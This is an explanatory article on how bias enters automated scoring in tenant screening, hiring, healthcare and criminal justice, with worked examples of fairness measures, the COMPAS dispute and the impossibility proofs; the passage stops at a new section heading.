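# How bias in AI decisions becomes embedded in housing, employment, healthcare and criminal justice

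## How a score becomes a decision, and where bias enters

Landlords, lenders, employers, hospitals and courts rely on statistical predictions when they decide who gets a home, a loan, an interview, a treatment or release from jail. The prediction is usually a score, a number for how likely a person is to miss the rent, default, suit a job, fall ill or be arrested again. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls the tools that make these predictions automated decision systems. The term covers anything from a simple regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person, to a large language model. The paper cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of Americans lived in a jurisdiction that used risk assessment tools in criminal cases.

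In the broadest sense, an AI system is biased when it systematically disadvantages a group, such as Black applicants or women, even if nobody intends it to. Past inequality can enter through the records a company collects, the outcome it chooses to predict, the cut-off it sets or the habits of the staff who read the result. Liu and colleagues distinguish between the prediction, the decision someone bases on it and the outcome that follows. This distinction also matters for bias, because an accurate prediction can still lead to an unfair decision.

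### From application to score

Suppose a woman applies for a flat in an American city. A few years ago, her previous landlord filed to evict her over a late payment but dropped the case after she paid. Her application fee pays for a background report. Most US landlords use such reports, according to *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022), a study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator.

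A screening company collects her credit history, criminal records and eviction records, largely through automated searches. Her record of paying rent, which a landlord would most like to see, is probably missing, because credit files include rental payments for only about 2% of renters. The dropped eviction case appears, quite possibly without its outcome. Adam Porton and colleagues, whom the CFPB cites, examined 3.6 million eviction records from 12 states and classed, on average, 22% of a state's cases as ambiguous or false.

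These eviction records bring in past inequality. Black and Hispanic renters, especially women, face a disproportionate share of eviction filings. The CFPB also cites a Federal Reserve study in which large corporate landlords filed at much higher rates than small ones, even after controlling for property quality and location. Whether a renter has a filing therefore depends partly on who the landlord was. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the term "historical bias" for inequality that would remain in the data even with perfect measurement and sampling. Eviction records have both historical bias and measurement problems.

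To turn the records into a score, the company needs a label, which is the recorded outcome that its model learns to predict. The records don't directly show whether someone was a good tenant, so vendors use substitutes. The CFPB found that two large vendors used different ones. TransUnion counted evictions, three or more late payments, and insufficient funds, while RealPage used payment defaults, the balance owed at departure, and move-outs. The same applicant could therefore be a good risk by one definition and a poor one by the other.

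A label does more harm when it mismeasures its target for some groups more than others. Suresh and Guttag give the example of arrest as a stand-in for crime; an arrest also depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. Hospitals have had a similar problem using medical spending as a stand-in for illness. In hiring, the label can be based on the existing workforce. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a vendor that has job applicants play online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model with at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The model therefore judged applicants suitable if they played like current employees.

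The company then trains the model on old files, adjusting the weights to reduce its total error. A group with few files adds little to that total, so the model can be badly wrong about its members with little effect on overall accuracy. Health datasets can contain very few records for some groups. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) drew on records from 208 US hospitals and ended up with 9,215 intensive care stays by White patients, 177 by Asian Americans and 84 by Native Americans. The researchers left out the last two groups as too small to study.

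More data would help there, but not everywhere. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague tries the same fix on a model that rates female job candidates too low, but it doesn't work. His labels are skewed ratings by human assessors, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the skew.

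### From score to refusal

Suppose the model gives the applicant 520 on a scale from 350 to 850. She may get the same score when she applies to another building, because the CFPB notes that other screening companies may resell TransUnion's score. One model's mistake about her can therefore affect her applications to unconnected landlords. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. It is common in hiring. According to figures cited by Bommasani and colleagues, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, in May 2023.

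A score refuses nobody until someone picks a threshold. The help page RentPrep's *A Credit Decision Report Doesn't Show The Specific Credit Score*, from a screening firm that uses the TransUnion score, gives these bands:

| Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 350–523 | Decline |
| 524–537 | Conditional |
| 538–559 | Low accept |
| 560–850 | Accept |

Her score of 520 is four points below the threshold for a conditional offer. A threshold reflects how many good tenants a landlord will turn away to avoid a bad one, a business judgement that data alone cannot settle. If one group's scores cluster just below the threshold, moving it by ten points changes that group's prospects far more than anyone else's. Hospitals face the same choice with different stakes. In an outside evaluation cited by Liu and colleagues, the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, missed 67% of patients with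 sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced even more alerts, which staff might ignore.

Landlords formally make the decision, but many defer to the score. In *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022), 209 landlords viewed simulated reports, and a displayed risk score moved their decisions more than the details of the record behind it. They also tended to treat a dismissed eviction filing like a completed eviction, though this applicant needs them to tell the two apart. The landlords were recruited online and most managed fewer than ten units, so the result is weak evidence about large firms. Staff at those firms may have no say at all. A researcher told Local Housing Solutions that in large, professionally managed buildings, a computer determines who is eligible and the manager has little authority to override it. In TechEquity's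 *Screened out of housing* (2024), a survey of 400 California landlords, almost two-thirds had received reports with some AI-generated score or recommendation. Deference adds no new bias, but it removes the last chance for a person to notice bias already in the score.

The landlord must then send her a notice. Under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the notice must name the company that supplied the report and state her rights to request a free copy within 60 days and to dispute errors. If the landlord used a credit score, the notice must also give the score and the main factors that lowered it. She receives this information after the refusal, and the CFPB reports that tenants and some researchers describe landlords' compliance as limited.

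A weak notice matters more for some groups because they are more exposed to the errors it should reveal. Some companies match court records to applicants using partial names. A quarter of the Hispanic population of the United States shares 26 surnames, so Hispanic applicants are more likely to be matched with a stranger's record. *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, of which about 17,200 concerned inaccurate information. Complaints cannot be used to calculate an error rate, since most people who lose a flat because of a wrong record may never find out.

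### The outcome nobody records

The last step is to record what happened. If a landlord refused an applicant, no one can record whether she would have paid the rent. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the system's decisions determine whose outcomes are known. A court sees new arrests and missed hearings only among defendants whom a judge released. In child welfare, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out, an agency can observe some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, only in the cases it chose to investigate.

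The gap causes harm when the company retrains its model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example with one feature. The rule accepts only people who have the feature, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on only the accepted people raises the feature's weight to the largest value the model allows. People who lack the feature have no effect on the weight, because none of them are in the data. A landlord who refuses everyone with an eviction filing has the same problem, because the records will never include a tenant with a filing who paid on time.

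Lenders have a partial remedy called reject inference, described in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). They estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved and add the estimates to the training data. One method is to extrapolate from accepted applicants. This works if rejected applicants resemble accepted ones with similar files, which is hard to check without lending to some of those rejected.

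### Why deleting race does not remove it

The screening company may never have known the applicant's race. Leaving race and sex out of the data, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, or blindness, fails as a safeguard because other facts carry the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on fair classification, called this redundant encoding. It gave the well-known example of redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of color.

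*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loan records, which don't include skin colour. People from one postcode often defaulted, so the model gives new applicants from there lower scores. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the bank has marked down a racial group without recording anyone's race. The postcode is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another.

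Banning postcodes would not solve the problem, because any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce an association between its target and a protected characteristic (*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, 2024). Suppose that 10% of White tenants and 20% of Black tenants in the old files are labelled "bad outcome". A model that predicts this label well has to give Black tenants higher risk scores on average, or its predictions would be wrong on average for at least one group. This is true whether the 20% reflects missed rent or landlords who file too readily against Black tenants.

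*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, where one feature is linked to the group, from complex proxies, where several features are linked to it together. A name on a CV is a simple proxy, while a browsing history, an example from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), is a complex one.

Velichkovska and colleagues found that a model could distinguish Black from White intensive-care patients using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. They studied 844 patients from each group, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The model's area under the curve was 0.74, which means that, given one random patient from each group, it ranks the pair correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen through the skin and whose readings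 vary with skin colour. In a separate comparison without blood pressure, models using oximeter readings reached 0.72, while those using oxygen measured through a line in the artery reached 0.60.

This does not show that any treatment model uses race in that way. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes the claim that zip code is a proxy for race in lending from the claim that a particular credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race. The first claim is that zip code could reveal a person's race. Establishing the second requires evidence about what drives that model's output.

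An institution could delete the proxies as well. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* reports that some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables for this purpose. But some variables are linked to a protected group and also have a direct bearing on the outcome. In the United States, income correlates with race, but it also affects whether someone can pay the rent. The paper cites a Federal Reserve definition that counts a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link with the group, so income would clearly not count. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst concluded that the only way to ensure decisions do not systematically disadvantage protected groups is to accept less accurate decisions overall. Their conclusion has force, but "accurate" here means accurate against the label, and where the label is an eviction filing or an arrest, some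 of that accuracy is not worth keeping.

### Three meanings of bias

People who call a system biased may mean that it treats similar cases differently, as when two files match in everything except the name and one gets a lower score. They may mean that its error rates differ between groups, so that among tenants who would have paid, it flags a larger share of one group than of another. Or they may mean unequal outcomes, such as one group getting fewer flats.

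A decision can meet one of these standards of fairness and fail another. A model that isn't given names or race will score identical files identically, but it can still reject far more Black applicants if they have more eviction filings. A landlord could also accept exactly half of each group, choosing carefully in the group with plenty of data and more or less at random in the other. Acceptance rates would then be equal, but good tenants in the second group would be rejected more often. Formal measures of fairness build on these ideas, and some of those measures conflict mathematically.

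US law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. A disparate treatment claim alleges intentional discrimination, meaning that a discriminatory motive lay behind the decision. A disparate impact claim requires no motive and challenges a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, though the current reach of disparate impact law is in dispute.

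Employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to spot such a practice. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A ratio under 0.8 prompts scrutiny, so this employer would have needed to select at least 40 Black applicants to avoid it.

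The standard that Bommasani and colleagues apply adds a test for chance. It divides the gap between the two rates by the gap one would expect from random variation, using the pooled selection rate of 80 in 200, or 0.4:

z = (0.5 − 0.3) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.9

A z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, so this gap is significant. If the figures were 5 of 10 and 3 of 10, the ratio would still be 0.6, but z would drop to about 0.9, and chance could easily explain the difference.

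The ratio also changes with the threshold. If the same employer lowered the threshold until 80 White and 68 Black applicants passed, the ratio would be 0.85, which the rule would not flag, even though the model and its scores had not changed. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it cannot show why the gap exists.

### Scoring models and language models

The systems described so far are scoring models. Each takes a fixed list of inputs and returns a number, and its developer trained it on past cases labelled for one particular decision. An auditor who has the model can rerun it on the same file and get the same score.

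A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. An employer can give it a CV and ask for a rating without supplying any past hires, which changes where bias enters. The employer has not chosen a label, and selective labels are not an immediate concern unless the employer trains the model further on its own records. Proxies are much harder to list, because the text may include the applicant's name, school, clubs and turns of phrase, and the model brings associations from everything it was trained on. The rating can also change with the wording of the request. The later steps stay the same. Someone still turns the rating into a yes or no, staff may still defer to it, and thousands of employers may be using the same model.

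### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single method can examine all these steps. A mathematical proof can establish that certain fairness goals are incompatible for any scoring system, given its assumptions, but it cannot show how any real system behaves. Simulations can show what would happen over many rounds if a model kept learning from its own decisions, but the results depend on how realistic the behaviour assumed by the researchers is. Researchers need the records of deployed systems to find out what happened to actual people, and on what scale, but those records usually lack outcomes for the people the system refused and rarely isolate a cause.

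Controlled tests are better at identifying causes. In a name-swap test, the researcher submits files that are identical except for a sign of race or sex, so any consistent difference in the result comes from that sign. This detects unequal treatment of similar cases but misses bias that works through unequal histories. Researchers can use trials and policy changes to measure how scores change the decisions that judges, doctors or landlords make. Surveys can estimate how common the systems are, but only as far as respondents know and are willing to say. Lawsuits show which harms the law will recognise and sometimes force companies to disclose how a system works, but many end in settlements that leave the facts undecided.

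## The fairness measures and the proof that they conflict

The best-known dispute over fairness measures began in Broward County, Florida, which uses COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe, to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and COMPAS rates their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It considers more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history, but not race.

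In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had rated in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They compared errors among 7,214 people with two years of records. They counted people as flagged if they scored 5 or more, and as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing.

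Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had given low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants. Its errors therefore tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by White defendants.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge, arguing that ProPublica's error rates ignored the two groups' different base rates and that the scores were equally accurate for both. ProPublica's own figures gave this some support, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged White defendants were later arrested again. Individual scores also meant much the same thing for both groups. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed about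 5,000 of the cases and found that 60% of White defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

Both sides calculated correctly, but they divided by different totals. ProPublica calculated what share of the people with no new arrest had been flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people COMPAS flagged had a new arrest.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that when preparing the data, ProPublica had mistakenly applied its two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, and so kept over 40% more reoffenders than it should have. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It does not change the false positive rates, which depend only on people with no new arrest, but the base rates and the shares of correct flags in ProPublica's tables are too high.

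### The measures, from one table

All the measures in the dispute start from a count of who was flagged and who reoffended. These are ProPublica's counts for Black defendants:

| | No new arrest | New arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score (1–4) | 990 | 532 | 1,522 |
| Flagged (5–10) | 805 | 1,369 | 2,174 |
| Total | 1,795 | 1,901 | 3,696 |

The false positive rate, or FPR, comes from the "no new arrest" column: 805 / 1,795 is 45%. The false negative rate, or FNR, comes from the "new arrest" column: 532 / 1,901 is 28%. Reading along the "flagged" row instead gives the share of flags that were correct, 1,369 / 2,174, or 63%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV. The same sums for the 2,454 White defendants allow a comparison:

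| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrests / everyone) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Each fairness measure requires some of these figures to match across groups. Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to be flagged, and COMPAS fails it by 24 percentage points. Predictive parity requires the same PPV, which COMPAS nearly meets. Equalised odds requires the same false positive and false negative rates, and COMPAS has large gaps between groups in both.

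COMPAS scores are calibrated if, at each score from 1 to 10, the same share of each group has the outcome. At a score of 7, for example, the shares are 60% and 61%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked all ten scores and found COMPAS approximately calibrated by race.

A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose a system flags people at two scores, one meaning a 60% risk and the other an 80% risk. The scores are calibrated because each means the same risk in both groups. If one group's flagged members are split evenly between the two scores, 70% of its flags will be correct. If three-quarters of the other group's flagged members have the lower score, only 65% of that group's flags will be correct, so the system fails predictive parity.

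Some papers call demographic parity "statistical parity" or "independence", and equalised odds "error rate balance" or "separation". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) groups calibration and predictive parity together as "sufficiency". Calibration is the oldest of these tests of fairness. Researchers in educational testing introduced it in the 1960s, according to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018). The same paper shows that, under fairly general conditions, ordinary training for accuracy often produces calibration even when no one aims for it. Such training doesn't tend to equalise error rates, so a developer who does nothing about fairness will often end up with roughly what Northpointe had, a calibrated model whose error rates differ between groups.

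There are good reasons to want either property. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for another, a judge would have a reason to consider race when reading it. Unequal error rates can lead directly to unequal punishment. Chouldechova calculates the effect for a hypothetical court that gives flagged defendants longer sentences. If those sentences are 12 months longer, then among people who would have no new arrest, Black defendants serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6, months more than White defendants.

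Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

### Why the error rates come apart

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that four groups of scholars, working separately, asked whether a score could be equally predictive for both races and also make mistakes equally often for each. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, had hoped to repair the formula, but all four groups concluded that no formula could do both while the base rates differed.

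Chouldechova's version of the argument needs only the two-by-two table. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The outcome occurs for pN of them, and the system catches all but the share it misses:

correct flags = pN × (1 − FNR)

If 75% of flags are correct, there is one wrong flag for every three correct ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one:

wrong flags = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

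The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people for whom the outcome does not occur, which is (1 − p)N. The N cancels, leaving:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This equation follows from the definitions of the measures, so it holds for any method of flagging people. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, every term on the right is equal except p/(1 − p), so the false positive rates must differ unless every flag is correct. In that case, PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever the base rates.

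Suppose a system screens two groups of 1,000 people each. The base rate, which is the share of people it is meant to flag, is 50% in the first group and 25% in the second. In both groups, 75% of its flags are correct and it misses 40% of the people it is meant to flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome occurs | 500 | 250 |
| Correct flags (60% of these) | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong flags (one for every three correct) | 100 | 50 |
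| Outcome does not occur | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 50/750 = 6.7% |

A person who would not have reoffended is three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones, and those wrong flags are spread over fewer people who would not have reoffended.

The identity also shows roughly how much of the COMPAS gap comes from the base rates. Across all defendants, 61% of flags were correct and the tool missed 37% of reoffenders. If those two figures are used for both races, with base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, the formula gives false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The real rates were 45% and 23%, so most of the gap would have remained even if the tool had missed Black and White reoffenders equally often.

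Someone who wants to equalise the false positive rates has to give up something else. In the example, the arithmetic allows these combinations, with group A's figure first:

| | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% / 75% | 40% / 40% | 20% / 6.7% |
| Miss more people in A | 75% / 75% | 80% / 40% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
| Make more wrong flags in B | 75% / 50% | 40% / 40% | 20% / 20% |

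Keeping predictive parity means missing 400 of the 500 people in group A for whom the outcome occurs. Chouldechova found a similar result with COMPAS. Lowering the Black false positive rate to the White rate, while requiring flags to be correct equally often for both races, would raise the share of Black reoffenders the tool missed from 28% to around 70%.

Giving up predictive parity reduces accuracy less. Chouldechova told ProPublica that the COMPAS scores could be reinterpreted so that the tool was wrong equally often about Black and White defendants. Its predictions were then correct 59% of the time for White defendants, as before, and 69% of the time for Black defendants, up from 63%. But a flag no longer meant the same thing for both groups, and Chouldechova said, "You would have to treat people differently."

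### The proof for scores

The identity applies to a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the problem remains when the judge sees a probability instead.

They require three things of a score. It must be strictly calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome. The people who have the outcome, whom they call positives, must have the same average score in both groups, and so must the people who do not, the negatives. The two requirements on averages adapt equalised odds to scores, since they prevent a system from rating one group's harmless members as riskier, on average, than the other's.

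If scores are calibrated within each group, the average score in a group equals its base rate, b. For example, if 100 people in the group score 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them are positives. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of positives.

Now call the average score of positives x and that of negatives y. Positives make up a share b of the group and negatives the rest, so the group's average score is bx + (1 − b)y. Since this has to equal the base rate:

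bx + (1 − b)y = b

The values of x and y are the same in both groups, but b is not. With base rates of 50% and 25%, there are two equations:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, or x + y = 1

0.25x + 0.75y = 0.25, or x + 3y = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2y = 0, so y is 0 and x is 1. Scores can't be above 1 or below 0, so every positive must score exactly 1 and every negative exactly 0, which is perfect prediction. Any other pair of unequal base rates gives the same answer, because the equation can be rewritten as y = [b/(1 − b)] × (1 − x). If b/(1 − b) takes two different values while x and y stay fixed, y and 1 − x must both be 0.

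All three requirements can therefore be met only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, the two equations become the same, and at least one score meets all three requirements, though it may be a useless one that gives everybody the base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved this for scores, but decisions made by applying a threshold to a calibrated score can still have equal error rates across groups. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the exact condition under which a set of yes-or-no decisions can come from a calibrated score with a single threshold. In each group, the share of flagged people with the outcome must be at least as high as the threshold, and the share of unflagged people with it must be lower.

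The last row of the table of combinations meets this condition. In group A, 75% of flagged people and 33% of unflagged people have the outcome. In group B the shares are 50% and 14%. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and flag status, and the threshold is 40% for everyone, the score is calibrated and both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. Predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's identity requires. Among people who have the outcome, the average score is 0.58 in group A and 0.36 in group B. A court that looked only at the flags would find equal error rates and miss this difference in scores.

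Demographic parity also conflicts with the other measures. A calibrated score averages 0.5 in one group and 0.25 in the other, so it cannot have the equal averages that demographic parity requires. Even with equal error rates, the system in the same row of the table flags 400 people in group A and 300 in group B. As *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, Barocas and colleagues showed that no two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are compatible. An institution therefore cannot resolve the conflict by dropping one of the three.

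### Adjusting thresholds to equalise errors

A developer willing to give up predictive parity can achieve equalised odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the measure and a way to meet it without retraining the model. The method needs only the existing score, each person's group, and past data on how scores and outcomes were related in each group.

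The method starts with a graph for each group, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share of positives caught on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point, and moving the threshold traces out a curve. A strict threshold sits near the bottom left, where the system catches few positives and wrongly flags few people, and a loose one sits near the top right. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point on their graphs.

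Separate thresholds let each group move along its own curve, but the groups can share a point only where their curves cross, and they may not cross anywhere useful. Hardt and colleagues address this by adding randomness. The system uses two thresholds for a group, flags everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and flags people in between at random with a set probability. This can put a group at points below its curve, but never above it. The shared point must therefore lie on or under the lowest curve, so the system predicts for everyone only as well as it does for the group it predicts worst.

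The two groups of 1,000 show what this can involve. Suppose the only information is the original flag, so there is no threshold to move. To bring group B to the same error rates as group A, the system removes 10% of group B's flags at random and flags a random 15% of its unflagged members. This keeps 135 of the 150 correct flags and adds 15 new ones, so the total is still 150. It also keeps 45 of the 50 wrong flags and adds 105, which raises group B's false positive rate from 6.7% to 20%. The error rates now match, but 100 more people in group B are wrongly flagged, with no benefit to group A.

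A finer score makes it possible to rely more on moving the thresholds and less on chance. Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, Black, Hispanic and White borrowers. They assumed that a lender profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and calculated the most it could earn under several rules. They also tested a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan whatever their race but allows defaulters' chances to differ.

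| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With the same threshold for everyone, Black borrowers who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than White ones. Under demographic parity, the White borrowers had the harder time. Equal opportunity cannot cost the lender more than equalised odds, because it imposes only half of the same requirement, but the other differences in cost depend on the data. The researchers counted a default on any account, which is far more common than a default on a new loan, so the percentages are not forecasts for a real lender.

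Hardt and colleagues argue that their rule puts the cost of poor predictions on the right party. A lender that predicts badly for a small group loses money, and it can respond by collecting better information, which the borrowers cannot do. This argument works when a wrong decision costs the lender profit, but it is less convincing for a jail, where some of the harm from equalising errors could fall on people in group B who are newly flagged.

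### What can be kept alongside calibration

Courts and hospitals may be unwilling to give up calibration, since staff need to know what a score means. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) examined how much of equalised odds is compatible with calibration. They found that a calibrated score can satisfy one equal-error requirement, such as equal false positive rates, but never two unless its predictions are perfect.

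Their reasoning uses the averages from Kleinberg's proof. They treat the average score of negatives, y, as a generalised false positive rate, and the average shortfall of positives from a perfect score, 1 − x, as a generalised false negative rate. Calibration makes the two proportional within each group. In group A, with a base rate of 50%, y equals 1 − x, while in group B, with a base rate of 25%, y is a third of 1 − x. On a graph these are two straight lines that meet only where both errors are zero. A developer can match one error between the groups by choosing a point on each line, but the other error will then differ.

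Reaching that point requires making the score worse for the group with the lower error. Pleiss and colleagues do this by discarding the scores of a randomly chosen share of that group and reporting the group's base rate instead. The score stays calibrated because people chosen at random from group B have, on average, a 25% chance of the outcome.

Suppose negatives average 0.20 in group A and 0.10 in group B. To raise group B's figure to 0.20, the system has to withhold the scores of two-thirds of the group:

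(0.20 − 0.10) / (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.67

Negatives in the two groups now have the same average score. But positives in group B, who averaged 0.70 before, now average 0.40, compared with 0.80 in group A. Closing the gap between negatives has widened the gap between positives from 0.10 to 0.40. A hospital using such a score would have discarded its information about most of group B's patients, and Pleiss and colleagues accept that most practitioners would object. They also prove that, if no better score is available for the group with the higher error, no other method can meet both requirements with fewer errors.

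Sometimes even this is impossible. If negatives in group A averaged 0.30, group B could not match them, because withholding every score in group B raises the average for its negatives only to 0.25. Pleiss and colleagues found this problem with COMPAS. Matching the false positive rate for Black defendants would have required a score for White defendants that was worse than giving all of them the base rate. COMPAS predicts only moderately well, so its scores contained too little information for withholding them to equalize the rates. ProPublica found that it correctly ranks the risk of a random pair of defendants about 64% of the time.

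The method did better on a dataset of heart patients, where the researchers wanted overall error to be the same for middle-aged and older adults, with a missed diagnosis counting three times as much as a false alarm. The two groups were already close on this measure, so the system had to withhold little information. In a third test, on predicting income, they equalised the false negative rate for men and women, and the gap in false positive rates grew. They concluded that the most useful change to COMPAS would be better predictions for Black defendants, from more data or more informative features. More accurate predictions shrink both kinds of error and the gap between them, which none of the adjustments can do.

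### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that a conflict exists, but its size varies. If the base rates in the worked example were 30% and 25%, the false positive rates would be 8.6% and 6.7%, and many people would accept that gap. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) argue that the theorem has made practitioners too pessimistic. They show that if we allow small differences between groups, many models can satisfy measures that are incompatible when they must hold exactly.

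Allowing differences of a few percentage points between groups may leave plenty of room to nearly meet all three requirements, even with an imperfect score and unequal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score that nearly meets all three must be nearly perfect, or the base rates must be nearly equal. But their result describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. Chouldechova found that letting the share of correct flags differ slightly between races allowed a wide range of error rates for COMPAS. Whether there is enough room in a particular case has to be measured.

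The proofs also treat the label as accurate. The "base rate" in the COMPAS data is the rate of new arrests, and many offences never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Arrests also depend on where police patrol, so the records can miss more offences in one group than in another. Suppose groups A and B both reoffend at a rate of 50%, but police catch every reoffender in A and only half of those in B. The records will show base rates of 50% and 25%. Every step of the proof will still apply to those records, but the conflict will come from the policing. A calibrated score can predict arrests equally well in both groups and still overstate the difference in their behaviour.

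Both proofs concern outcomes that either happen or don't. Some systems instead predict an amount, such as next year's medical costs. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that the impossibility holds for these predictions under certain conditions, but not in general.

Hardt and colleagues show a further limit of these measures by describing two lending systems. In one, the score draws on race, or on a proxy for it such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, it depends only on wealth, which differs by race and directly affects whether people repay. Many people would object more to the first system, but the researchers construct the two so that each combination of score, outcome and race is equally common in both. No measure calculated from only those three things can distinguish the systems, including every measure in the COMPAS dispute. Hardt and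 colleagues therefore offer their own measure as a way to find problems to investigate, and say that passing it does not prove a system fair.

The proofs apply to any method of assigning risk, including a judge's estimate made without a computer, so they are not a reason to prefer human judgement to software. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a fairness measure. Choosing one depends on arguments about how much harm each kind of error does and who should bear it.

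A court can also change what happens to people flagged as high risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that a jurisdiction could end money bail and use something like electronic monitoring, instead of using scores to decide who must pay bail. The false positive rates would still differ by race, but a false positive would no longer put someone in jail. In Broward County, officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores in response to its findings or the research that followed.

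## Which fairness measure should give way

The proofs do not settle which fairness measure should give way. Some philosophers and statisticians would keep calibration and let error rates differ. Others treat unequal error rates as a warning that a court or lender should act on. Some researchers think the conflict is often small enough to tolerate, and some critics think the argument over scores distracts from the decisions people base on them.

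### The case for calibration

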